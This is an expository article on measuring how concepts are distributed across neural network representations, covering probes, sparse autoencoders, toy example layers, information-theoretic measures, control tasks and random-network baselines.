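# Measuring how concepts are distributed across neural network representations

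## Concepts, features and probes

An artificial neural network turns each input, such as a sentence or an image, into a series of long lists of numbers, one list per layer, and computes its output from the last list. These lists often contain information about properties of the input that people have words for, such as whether a text is French, whether a comment is toxic, or whether a name belongs to an athlete. Researchers who study how such a property is distributed want to know which numbers in a list carry the information. One number might carry all of it, ten numbers might each carry all of it, or it might exist only in the joint pattern of thousands of numbers, none of which is reliable alone. The difference matters in practice because a developer who monitors a network for toxicity by watching one number will miss any information that only the other numbers carry.

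### Representations, neurons and bases

For each input, a network computes a list of numbers at each layer. This list is the input's *representation* at that layer, and each number in it is an *activation*. Language models split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate list for each token. To study a property of a whole text, researchers often average the lists over its tokens, as Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues did in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) for the language a document was written in.

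A *concept* is a property of the input that people can label, such as "is French". A *feature* is one coordinate of the representation under study. Published work uses "feature" inconsistently. Most researchers who write about superposition (defined below), including Gurnee and colleagues, use it for the property of the input itself. Gurnee and colleagues concede that the field has no agreed definition.

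The most familiar kind of feature is a *neuron*, one hidden unit of a network layer. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, alternate between attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which process each token separately. In a transformer, a neuron is one unit of an MLP block after its nonlinearity, a function applied to each number separately. The simplest example, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. The models in Gurnee and colleagues' study range from about 12,000 neurons to about 524,000.

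A representation of d numbers is a point in d-dimensional space, and information can lie along any *direction* in that space. A direction is a list of d weights. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the products gives the representation's position along that direction, so a neuron is the direction with weight 1 on one coordinate and 0 on the rest. The standard example of a direction that is not a neuron comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words at a language model's input. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result close to the vector for "queen", which suggests that gender has a direction. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) adopt the working hypothesis that networks represent concepts as directions.

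A *basis* is the set of axes used to describe a representation. Rotating the axes changes the points' coordinates but not their positions or the distances between them, so whether a concept occupies one feature or several depends on the choice of axes. Elhage, Hume and colleagues call a basis *privileged* when something in the architecture, such as a nonlinearity, makes its directions special. For example, if two neurons have values (1, −1), ReLU turns them into (1, 0). Rotating the axes by 45 degrees first gives the same point coordinates (√2, 0). ReLU leaves these unchanged, and rotating the axes back gives (1, −1). The axes along which ReLU acts therefore affect what the layer computes. A privileged basis makes it sensible to ask whether a neuron stands for a concept, but doesn't guarantee that it does.

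The *residual stream* has no such nonlinearity. It is the running vector from which each transformer layer reads its input and to which the layer adds its output. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. A layer reads the stream h by multiplying it by a matrix W_in, and writes to it through another matrix W_out. Suppose we choose any rotation R and replace h with Rh, every W_in with W_in R⁻¹, and every W_out with R W_out. Each layer then receives W_in R⁻¹Rh, which equals W_in h, as before. If we ignore a normalisation step, the model behaves identically with completely different coordinates, so there is no reason to expect the 412th number in the stream to have a particular meaning.

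Trained models do not quite fit this argument. Tim Dettmers reported that in large transformers certain coordinates of the stream reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, reproduced the effect in a 200-million-parameter model, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 outlier coordinates out of 1,280. They then trained models with random rotations inserted wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. These models performed essentially as well as the original, and the extreme values disappeared from the stream, so transformers evidently do not need the special coordinates. The researchers provisionally attribute the effect to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so favours the coordinates in which the weights are expressed.

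### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict a concept from a representation. Researchers run the network on labeled inputs, record the activations at one layer, and fit one weight per feature plus a constant, leaving the network unchanged. A linear probe computes w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_d a_d + b, where the a's are activations, and predicts that the concept is present when the total is above zero. For example, with weights 2, −1 and 0 and a constant of −0.5, the activations (1, 0.5, 3) give 2 − 0.5 + 0 − 0.5 = 1, so the probe predicts that the concept is present. The probe's accuracy is its share of correct predictions on inputs not used for fitting. The weights form a direction, so fitting a linear probe means searching for a direction that separates inputs with the concept from inputs without it. Researchers can also limit the probe to a few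 features, as Gurnee and colleagues did to locate individual neurons. High accuracy shows that a classifier of this kind can extract the information, but not that the network uses it.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a second network, trained without labels, that rewrites a representation as a longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Each number in the list is called a *latent*. In the version described in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an encoder computes the latents as f = ReLU(W_e(x − b_d) + b_e), where x is the original representation and W_e, b_d and b_e are learned weights and constants. A decoder then rebuilds the representation as x ≈ b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is the learned direction for one latent. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt version plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents. Activating a latent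 lowers this total only if it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty, so most latents stay at zero on any given input. Bricken and colleagues trained such autoencoders on 8 billion samples from a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, one of which responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that fetch web pages) and Korean text. They tried autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents and analysed one with 4,096 in detail. Researchers continue to extend the method, for example with a "turn-averaged" variant in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), but they disagree about whether latents improve on neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as latents.

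### One cell per concept, or many

Neuroscientists debated how single neurons relate to concepts long before language models existed. A *grandmother cell* is a neuron that responds only to one specific, meaningful stimulus, such as one's grandmother. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) traces the term to a story Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT around 1969. In the story, a neurosurgeon removes some 18,000 cells that respond only to a mother, and the patient afterwards remembers food his mother cooked but not who cooked it. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same kind of cell in 1967. Gross notes that many cells may respond identically to the same grandmother, so a patient could lose one or two without losing the concept.

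Recordings support a weaker claim. Gross's own group found neurons in monkeys that fire selectively to faces or hands, but even the most selective face cells usually respond to a variety of faces. Later recordings from human patients found neurons that fired to pictures of the actress Jennifer Aniston. The researchers who made these recordings argued in Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept* that finding one such neuron strongly suggests there are others. The neuron that responded to Aniston also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the sitcom *Friends* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026, *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*).

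In *Distributed Representations*, Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986) contrasted two ways for artificial networks to represent entities. In a *local* representation, each entity has its own computing unit. In a *distributed* representation, each entity is represented by a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit helps represent many entities. They argued mainly that distributed representations are more efficient. If each unit responds to any point within a zone of radius r, and the zones overlap, a moving point changes the set of active units each time it crosses a zone boundary. Larger zones give it more boundaries to cross. With n units in a k-dimensional space, precision grows in proportion to n·rᵏ⁻¹, so doubling the radius in six dimensions makes the code 32 times more precise, even though each unit responds less specifically. This advantage disappears when many nearby points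 are present at once, because the active units no longer identify which combination of points activated them.

Hinton and colleagues also tested how damage affects a small network. They trained it to link 20 letter strings to arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units, each of which served many words, and it reached 99.9% accuracy. Removing any one intermediate unit typically raised the error rate slightly for several words, rather than wiping out one word as the loss of its only grandmother cell would.

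*Sparse coding* lies between local and dense coding. Foldiak and Endres (2008), in *Sparse coding*, rank codes by the fraction of neurons active at one time. With N on/off neurons, a local code can represent at most N items, while a dense code can represent 2ᴺ because it uses every combination. A sparse code represents each item by the activity of a small subset of neurons. Ten neurons can therefore represent 10 items with a local code, 1,024 with a dense code, and 120 with a sparse code that activates exactly three neurons per item. Local codes are easy to decode, but nothing learned about one item carries over to another. Dense codes can represent far more items, but a decoder must read the whole population. Foldiak and Endres regard the sparse code as a favourable compromise, and there is evidence that brains use something like it. Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell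 receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained an algorithm to describe natural images sparsely, and it learned elements resembling the cells of the primary visual cortex.

Knauer and Rodner (2026), in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*, looked for grandmother cells in TabPFN, an artificial neural network that makes predictions from tables of data. They compared its neurons' activations with the diagnostic codes of emergency patients. Most neurons were not selective for any code. On a selectivity scale from 0 to 1, the most selective neuron scored 0.73, which Knauer and Rodner consider moderate and too low for a grandmother cell.

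A feature is *monosemantic* if it stands for one concept and *polysemantic* if it stands for several unrelated ones, like one neuron that responded to both citations and Korean text. In *superposition*, a network stores more concepts than it has dimensions, which it can do by letting the concepts' directions overlap.

Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, points out that "distributed" covers two different strategies, composition and superposition. In composition, a network with one unit for red and one for square can represent a red square by switching on both, so whatever it learns about red applies to every red shape. Superposition uses fewer units but loses much of that benefit, and the two strategies compete for the same space. Roughly speaking, m on/off units can represent m concepts that combine freely, or exponentially many in m if only one occurs at a time.

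For measurement, a concept is *localised* if one or a few features carry it, and *distributed* if many features carry it or many are needed to recover it. Distributed concepts therefore include two different cases. In the first, many features each carry the whole concept, so any one of them is enough to recover it. In the second, each feature gives only weak evidence of the concept, so it can be recovered only by combining many of them.

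### Six toy layers

The six small invented layers below show such differences exactly. In each, the concept is a yes/no property that half of all inputs have. Features are on (1) or off (0), except in MIXED PAIR. Any features in a layer beyond those described are unrelated to the concept.

| Layer | Features and their relation to the concept | Example with the concept | Example without it |
|---|---|---|---|
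| SINGLE | One feature equals the concept | 1 | 0 |
| COPIES | Ten features each equal the concept | 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| VOTES | Many features each agree with the concept 70% of the time, independently given the concept | 1 0 1 1 1 0 1 … | 0 0 1 0 0 1 0 … |
| SUBTYPES | The concept "athlete" is the union of five equally common sports, with one feature per sport | 0 0 1 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 |
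| MIXED PAIR | Two independent concepts A and B, coded +1 and −1, appear only as A + B and A − B | 0, 2 (A = +1, B = −1) | −2, 0 (A = −1, B = −1) |
| PARITY | The concept is true when exactly one of two independent features is on | 1 0 | 1 1 |

SINGLE is the purest form of the grandmother cell, and COPIES is closer to Lettvin's story, with ten mother cells instead of 18,000. In VOTES, each feature is on with probability 0.7 when the concept is present and 0.3 when it is absent. "Independently given the concept" means that, once we know whether the concept is present, an error by one feature doesn't change the probability of an error by another. Features in a real network share inputs and will often err together, so VOTES is an idealisation.

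SUBTYPES is based on a case from Gurnee and colleagues, who found neurons that activate for the names of particular kinds of athlete. A probe for "athlete" might therefore need several neurons, even though each has a clear meaning. On inspection, most of these neurons proved to be general sport neurons, and the hockey neuron seemed to respond to Canada. In the toy version, every athlete plays exactly one sport, so each sport accounts for a tenth of all inputs and no two sport features are ever on together. Gurnee and colleagues would also use this pattern to tell a union of subtypes from superposition in a real model. It is debatable whether such a layer represents "athlete" at all. Olah considers a similar code, with separate units for red circles, red squares and so on, and argues that it does not represent "red" as such, even though a linear probe could predict "red" by adding up the right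 units.

In MIXED PAIR, A is the concept under study and B is a second, unrelated balanced concept. Suppose A is "is French" and B is "is a question". A French statement has A = +1 and B = −1, so the first feature, A + B, is 0 and the second, A − B, is 2. Half the sum of the two features is exactly A, and half their difference is B. The layer is the pair (A, B) with its axes turned by 45 degrees, apart from a stretch and a flip. Olah calls this a trivial sense of "distributed", since the geometry is unchanged, and notes that on/off neurons alone cannot demonstrate it. The features of MIXED PAIR therefore take three values, −2, 0 and 2.

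PARITY is the exclusive-or problem, in which each feature is on half the time. Hinton and colleagues illustrate it with a tiny vocabulary in which "wig" and "leg" are words but "weg" and "lig" are not. One feature records whether the first letter is w, and the other records whether the second letter is e. A string is a word when exactly one of these features is on. Neither letter alone helps predict whether the string is a word, and no connection strengths from the two features to a single decision unit can classify all four strings correctly. Hinton and colleagues solved this by adding units for combinations of letters, one for "wi" and one for "le".

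## What a probe's accuracy shows about a concept's presence

A concept is *decodable* from a representation if a classifier of a specified kind can use the representation to predict the concept better than chance on new inputs. Researchers cite high probe accuracy as evidence for three different claims. The weakest is that the activations contain information about the concept, so some function of them, however complicated, predicts it. A stronger claim is that a given kind of classifier, such as a linear probe, can extract that information. The strongest is that the network represents the concept explicitly, meaning that it has computed the concept and holds it in a form that a simple readout can use, such as a single feature or direction.

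The PARITY layer shows how these claims differ. Its concept is true when exactly one of two features is on. The four possible inputs, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), are equally common. A probe that uses only one feature has an accuracy of 0.5, because the concept is true half the time whether that feature is on or off. A linear probe that uses both can get three of the four inputs right. For example, a probe that predicts the concept whenever a₁ + a₂ − 0.5 is above zero is wrong only on (1, 1).

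No linear probe can exceed 0.75 accuracy on these four inputs. To classify them all correctly, a probe with weights w₁ and w₂ and bias b would need w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0 for (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have the concept, and b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0 for (0, 0) and (1, 1), which don't. Adding the first pair of inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, which contradicts the sum of the second pair, w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0. A two-level decision tree that checks the first feature and then the second reaches 1.0, so the layer contains enough information to determine the concept but does not represent it explicitly.

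The choice of probe can matter as much in real models. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) tested probes that predict the language model DeepSeek-R1's final answer to a multiple-choice question from its activations during reasoning. The best linear probe was right 31.85% of the time, only slightly better than chance. A probe with an attention mechanism, which can learn which tokens to read from, was right 87.98% of the time.

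### Usable information

Shannon's mutual information, I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), is the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another. H(Y) is the uncertainty about the concept, in bits, and H(Y|X) is the uncertainty that remains once we know the representation. A balanced yes/no concept starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. SINGLE and PARITY both remove all of it, so each has 1 bit of mutual information with the concept, even though the concept is far easier to read from SINGLE.

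Mutual information also cannot show what a network achieves by processing its input. According to the *data processing inequality*, I(t(X);Y) ≤ I(X;Y) for any function t. Every layer of an image classifier is a function of the pixels, so no layer can contain more information about whether the image shows a dog than the pixels do. By this measure, the raw image is at least as good a representation as the network's best-organised layer.

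Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, compare this to intercepting encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the sender's plans, since unlimited computation could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone who can't. Their alternative, *V-information*, counts only what a chosen family of predictors V can use:

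I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X), where H_V(Y|X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[x](y)]

In this formula, f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f assigns to the true label y given x. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average log loss, in bits, that any predictor in the family V can achieve, and H_V(Y|∅) is the same quantity for predictors given no input. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

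Now let V be the family of linear probes that turn their total into a probability with the usual logistic function. For this family, SINGLE has 1 bit of V-information, and PARITY has 0 because the best such probe assigns a probability of 0.5 to every input. The rule that gets three of PARITY's four inputs right doesn't help, because its total is largest on (1, 1), the one input it gets wrong, and V-information penalizes confident errors heavily. If we add a third feature equal to a₁a₂, then a₁ + a₂ − 2a₁a₂ is exactly the concept, and the V-information rises from 0 to 1 bit, even though the extra feature contains no new information. *Data Checklist* (2024) notes that a transformation like this can only make existing information more usable.

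In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) used the measure to score the complexity of 10,000 directions in the next-to-last layer of ResNet50, an image classifier. The score for a direction z is K = 1 − (1/n) Σ I_V(f_ℓ(x) → z), where f_ℓ(x) is the representation at layer ℓ, n is the number of layers, and V is a family of linear probes. Directions for sky, sea and simple lines had low scores because linear probes could recover them from early layers. Directions for whiskers and insect legs were among the most complex. The score is based on the assumption that each layer makes a direction as linearly readable as possible, so it overstates the complexity of anything that early layers store in another form.

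### Control tasks

V-information makes the claim about a kind of classifier precise, but it doesn't show how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own learning. If a representation preserves the identity of each input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it, including tasks that the network never computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed measuring the probe's contribution with a second task whose labels are random.

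Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, in which a probe assigns one of 45 tags, such as noun or adjective, to each word in a sentence. To build the control task, they drew a random tag for every word in the vocabulary, with common tags drawn more often, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word, whatever the context. They trained the same kind of probe on these labels and tested it on new sentences. Since most words in the new sentences also appear in the training data, a probe can do well by recognising each word and memorising its tag. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

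The table gives results for ELMo, an early language model, in percent. The untrained network received ELMo's trained word embeddings as input.

| Probe and representation | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units, ELMo layer 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

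On ELMo's layer 1, the probe with a hidden layer is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task, but 21.6 points more accurate at memorising random tags. Its high accuracy on the real task is therefore weak evidence about ELMo's representations. Making the hidden layer much smaller barely reduced that accuracy and raised selectivity, the gap between accuracy on the real task and on random tags, to 16.6 points. Dropout, the most popular way to regularise probes at the time, did not reliably improve selectivity.

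Selectivity can also change how layers compare. Probes on layer 2 are more selective than probes on layer 1, though less accurate. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can read word identity more easily from layer 1 and use it as a shortcut to predict the part of speech.

A control task always gives a word the same tag, whereas in English a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) object that the ideal probe for a control task is a pure memoriser, so the task does not resemble the language task it is meant to match. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that accuracy on the control task drops substantially when the probes read from a randomly initialised model instead. Control accuracy thus depends on the representation as well as the probe, so low selectivity doesn't by itself show that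 the probe is too powerful.

The method also works only if the random labels follow a pattern that the probe could exploit. If the labels are random for each question or sequence, no probe can predict them for new ones, so chance accuracy on them doesn't show whether the original probe worked out the real answer itself. Such a control can still expose a leak between training and test data. Two papers used controls with this limitation. *Reasoning Theater* trained its attention probe on random labels and took the resulting chance accuracy as evidence that the probe reads out information rather than computing the answers itself. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes on networks given a parity task reached accuracies of 0.9997 or more, while control probes with labels shuffled across sequences stayed between 0.498 and 0.502.

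A better control targets the specific shortcut that researchers suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that distinguish successful hidden states from failed ones. Success rates differ between positions in the text, so a probe could do well just by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate. They compared probes by AUROC, the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 real probes scored higher than their controls, so position alone cannot explain the results. The average margin was 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

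### Description length

Researchers can also separate real tasks from random ones by shrinking the probe or its training set, but the result depends on the size they choose. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, instead measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels. The *description length* is the number of bits Alice must send so that Bob can reconstruct every label.

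In the *online code*, Alice sends the labels in blocks. She sends the first t₁ labels without a model, using log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of possible labels. She and the receiver then train the same probe on those labels, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. A label to which the probe gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits. After each block, they retrain on all the labels sent so far, until none are left.

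Encoding 100 balanced yes/no labels takes 100 bits without a probe. If a probe needs 10 examples before it gives each correct label a probability of 0.95, the code length is 10 + 90 × 0.074, or about 16.7 bits. If another probe needs 50 examples to reach the same probability and accuracy, its code length is 50 + 50 × 0.074, or about 53.7 bits, which is about three times as long.

The *variational code* accounts for the size of the probe instead. Alice sends the probe's weights, which take fewer bits when they need less precision, and then the labels compressed with that probe. Voita and Titov found that the two codes give closely matching results. The DCI-ES disentanglement scores use a related idea, tracking how a probe's loss falls as the probe grows.

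Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. On the word embeddings, the probe was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%). The description length, measured with a variational code, was 163 kilobits for the real tags and 267 for the random ones. On layer 1, the lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. Training with the variational code also removes unneeded units. Of the 1,000 units in each hidden layer, the probe on the embeddings kept 33 and 49 for the real tags, but 214 and 137 for the random ones. Across ten probe settings on the embeddings, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

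Description length still depends on the kind of probe and how it learns. A short code shows that the concept has a simple relation to the representation, but training the network may not have produced that relation, because the concept may already have a simple relation to the input.

### Untrained networks

To find out what a network's training contributed, researchers fit the same kind of probe to a network with the same design but random weights. These probes can be surprisingly accurate, because random weights scramble the input but usually preserve the information in it, and the words alone are a strong clue to many concepts.

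Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings and randomised everything above them. Probes for part of speech reached 97.8% accuracy on the first trained layer and 95.7% on the first random one. Probes that labelled phrases as noun phrases, verb phrases and so on reached 86.4% on the trained layer and 77.6% on the random one. The online codes for the phrase task were 570 kilobits for the trained layer, 1,081 for the random layer and 1,149 for the embeddings alone. Compared with the embeddings, the trained layer halved the code length, while the random layer reduced it by only about 6%.

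*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns this comparison into a statistical test. Researchers probe the trained network and B random ones, then calculate the p-value as (1 + the number of random networks that do at least as well as the trained one) / (B + 1). With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is about 0.0099. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found brain regions that appeared to respond when they used the standard analysis.

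The researchers applied the test to BERT, a language model, with probes for the sentiment of film reviews. Every trained layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the 100 random versions. For part of speech, only the middle layers passed the test. In a third experiment, the researchers predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the representations of their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The trained embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and trained layers did better than randomised ones.

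These results show that probe accuracy gives no evidence that training put information about sentiment into BERT's layers, though the layers may still contain it. What such a comparison shows also depends on which parts of the model are randomised. Keeping the trained embeddings, as in the place-name test, shows what the later layers add, while randomising everything shows what training as a whole adds.

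Recent studies outside language have also found that probes can score about as well on untrained networks as on trained ones. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) probed a network trained to generate molecules and an untrained copy. The copy scored within 0.036 of the trained network on every molecular property, and the scores for drug-likeness were 0.581 and 0.586. Only the trained network could generate good molecules, so the probes evidently did not detect what it had learned. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared trained models of brain recordings with random versions. The random versions classified sleep stages at least as well as the trained ones for three of six models, though training improved another model by 0.135. Two random versions of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115, so a single random network is an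 unreliable baseline.

Sparse autoencoders, whose latents many researchers use as features, raise the same question. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained them on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised copies. To score each latent, they had a language model describe it from texts that activate it, then use the description to pick out further activating examples. In many settings, latents from random models scored about as well as latents from trained ones, although the gap was clearer in the smallest models. However, latents in random models tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while those in trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. An understandable latent is therefore not necessarily a product of training,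 but the experiment doesn't rule out that trained models have more abstract ones.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found few readable concepts in random language models when it searched their original coordinates, without an autoencoder. In random versions of Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, none of 175 candidates reached the threshold, an AUROC of 0.75. In a random Mistral 7B, 11 did. The average score was 0.801 for the trained Qwen model and 0.608 for the random one. Random networks thus seem to pass some tests of interpretability much more easily than others.

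In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained language model but froze parts of the autoencoder at random values. They predicted concepts such as sentiment and profession from the single best latent. In one setting, accuracy was 0.70 with a frozen random decoder, the same as with a fully trained autoencoder, and 0.65 with a frozen random encoder. They suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance, a general risk when choosing the best feature from a large set.

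### Negative examples and correlated concepts

Even with a suitable baseline, a suitable probe can be accurate by detecting something other than the labelled concept that separates the positive examples from the negative ones. Suppose we want to find the concept "is about a politician", and the layer has one feature for "is about a person" and another for "is about politics". Texts about politicians activate both. The table shows the accuracy of each feature, and of a rule that requires both, when half the examples are about politicians.

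| Negative examples | Person feature | Politics feature | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather reports | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Texts about athletes | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Texts about tax law | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Half athletes, half tax law | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.0 |

With weather reports as negatives, a researcher could mistake a person feature or a politics feature for a politician feature. Using athletes as negatives rules out the person feature, and using texts about tax law rules out the politics feature, but only the mixed set rules out both. A linear probe can still reach an accuracy of 1.0 on the mixed set by adding the two features and requiring a total above 1.5, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the layer has a separate feature for politicians. The number of features a concept appears to need also depends on the dataset, because the probe needs only one feature with weather reports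 as negatives but two with the mixed set.

When a probe's negative examples express the opposite of a concept, its accuracy may not show that it can detect the concept's presence. For example, a probe that separates pleased reviews from angry ones detects whether sentiment is positive or negative, but may be no use for telling whether a text expresses sentiment at all. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which covers 17 concepts, uses negatives that are close in topic but lack the concept. For some concepts, however, the negatives express the opposite pole, and the researchers acknowledge that these texts still express the concept. They also found that about 72% of the pairs for one concept, data theft, had their labels reversed. A feature that tracked this concept perfectly would therefore have matched only about 28% of the labels, far fewer than its exact opposite.

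A probe can also score well because a few words separate the two classes in its dataset. To guard against this, *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) probed for moral content and fitted a second classifier on weighted word counts alone. It required the probe on the model's activations to beat this classifier by at least 10 percentage points.

Correlated concepts inflate accuracy in a similar way. In MIXED PAIR, A is "is French", B is "is a question", and the two features are A + B and A − B. When A and B are independent, the first feature equals 2 or −2 half the time, and either value determines A. Otherwise it is 0 and the probe is right half the time, so its overall accuracy is 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75. The second feature gives the same accuracy.

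Now suppose that we collect a dataset in which 90% of French texts are questions and 90% of other texts are not. A and B then agree 90% of the time, so the first feature has an accuracy of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95, and the second feature's accuracy falls to 0.1 + 0.45 = 0.55. The concept now appears to sit almost entirely in one feature, even though the network has not changed. A probe that detected only questions would have an accuracy of 0.9 for French.

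The most direct remedy is to balance the dataset, with equal numbers of French questions, French statements, other questions and other statements. Researchers can also test a probe on the labels of other concepts, as in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), where a probe that had learned only its own concept should score at chance on unrelated ones. They can also use *whitening*, which transforms the representation before the probe is fitted so that its coordinates are uncorrelated and have equal variance. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports substantial gains from this on several benchmarks, and the method doesn't require knowing which correlation is causing the problem. But if two concepts always occur together in the data, researchers cannot tell from accuracy on that data which one the probe has learned, and they need new examples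 in which one concept occurs without the other.

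## How well a single feature predicts a concept

The *feature capacity* of a representation for a concept is the highest accuracy with which any one of its features can predict the concept using a single threshold. The probe predicts that the concept is present when the feature is above the threshold, or below it if that is more accurate. When half the inputs have the concept, feature capacity ranges from 0.5 (chance) to 1.0.

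| Layer | Feature capacity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| SINGLE | 1.00 | The feature equals the concept |
| COPIES | 1.00 | Any of the ten features equals the concept |
| VOTES | 0.70 | Each feature agrees with the concept 70% of the time |
| SUBTYPES | 0.60 | A sport feature is right about every non-athlete (0.5) and one athlete in five (0.1) |
| MIXED PAIR | 0.75 | Predicting A when A + B is above 1 fails only when A = +1 and B = −1 |
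| PARITY | 0.50 | The concept is true half the time whether a feature is on or off |

SINGLE and COPIES have the same feature capacity, so feature capacity can't show whether one feature carries a concept or ten do. A low value also doesn't mean that the layer lacks the information. In SUBTYPES, MIXED PAIR and PARITY, for example, the features together determine the concept completely.

### Predicting a concept and responding to nothing else

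When researchers call a feature a "French neuron", they usually mean both that it predicts French and that it responds to nothing else. A feature can have one of these properties without the other. The hockey feature in SUBTYPES is on only for athletes, but it predicts "athlete" with just 0.6 accuracy. In MIXED PAIR, the feature A + B predicts B as well as it predicts A.

As with the politics feature in the previous section, a dataset may not show everything a feature responds to. If a neuron activates on both French text and chess notation, we won't see its response to chess in a dataset of news articles that contain no chess. To find it, we would have to start from the neuron and look at everything that activates it.

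Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, worked in this direction on the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents ran experiments on each neuron and wrote a description of it, and a judge model then used the description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a given passage. The judge was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text, which is an easy comparison, like the weather reports in the politician example. The researchers also found that most neurons have a single or dominant role, though some are polysemantic. A neuron's contributions to the network's output may be even less mixed. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found two unrelated contributions at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

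### Measures that disagree when a concept is rare

Most concepts are rare in ordinary text, which makes accuracy a poor measure, so researchers also use others. *Precision* is the share of a feature's activating inputs that have the concept, and *recall* is the share of inputs with the concept that activate the feature. *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. AUROC and mutual information, both defined in the previous section, also apply to single features.

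Suppose 100 of 10,000 texts are French, and three neurons are each either on or off. The narrow neuron is on for 20 French texts and no other texts. The middling neuron is on for 50 French texts and 50 others. The broad neuron is on for all 100 French texts and 400 others.

| Measure | Narrow | Middling | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Recall | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
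| Accuracy | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| F1 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| AUROC | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.014 | 0.025 | 0.045 |

The narrow neuron has the highest accuracy, the middling one has the highest F1, and the broad one has the highest AUROC and mutual information. The broad neuron is less accurate than a neuron that never turns on, which would score 0.990 because it would be right about all 9,900 texts without the concept.

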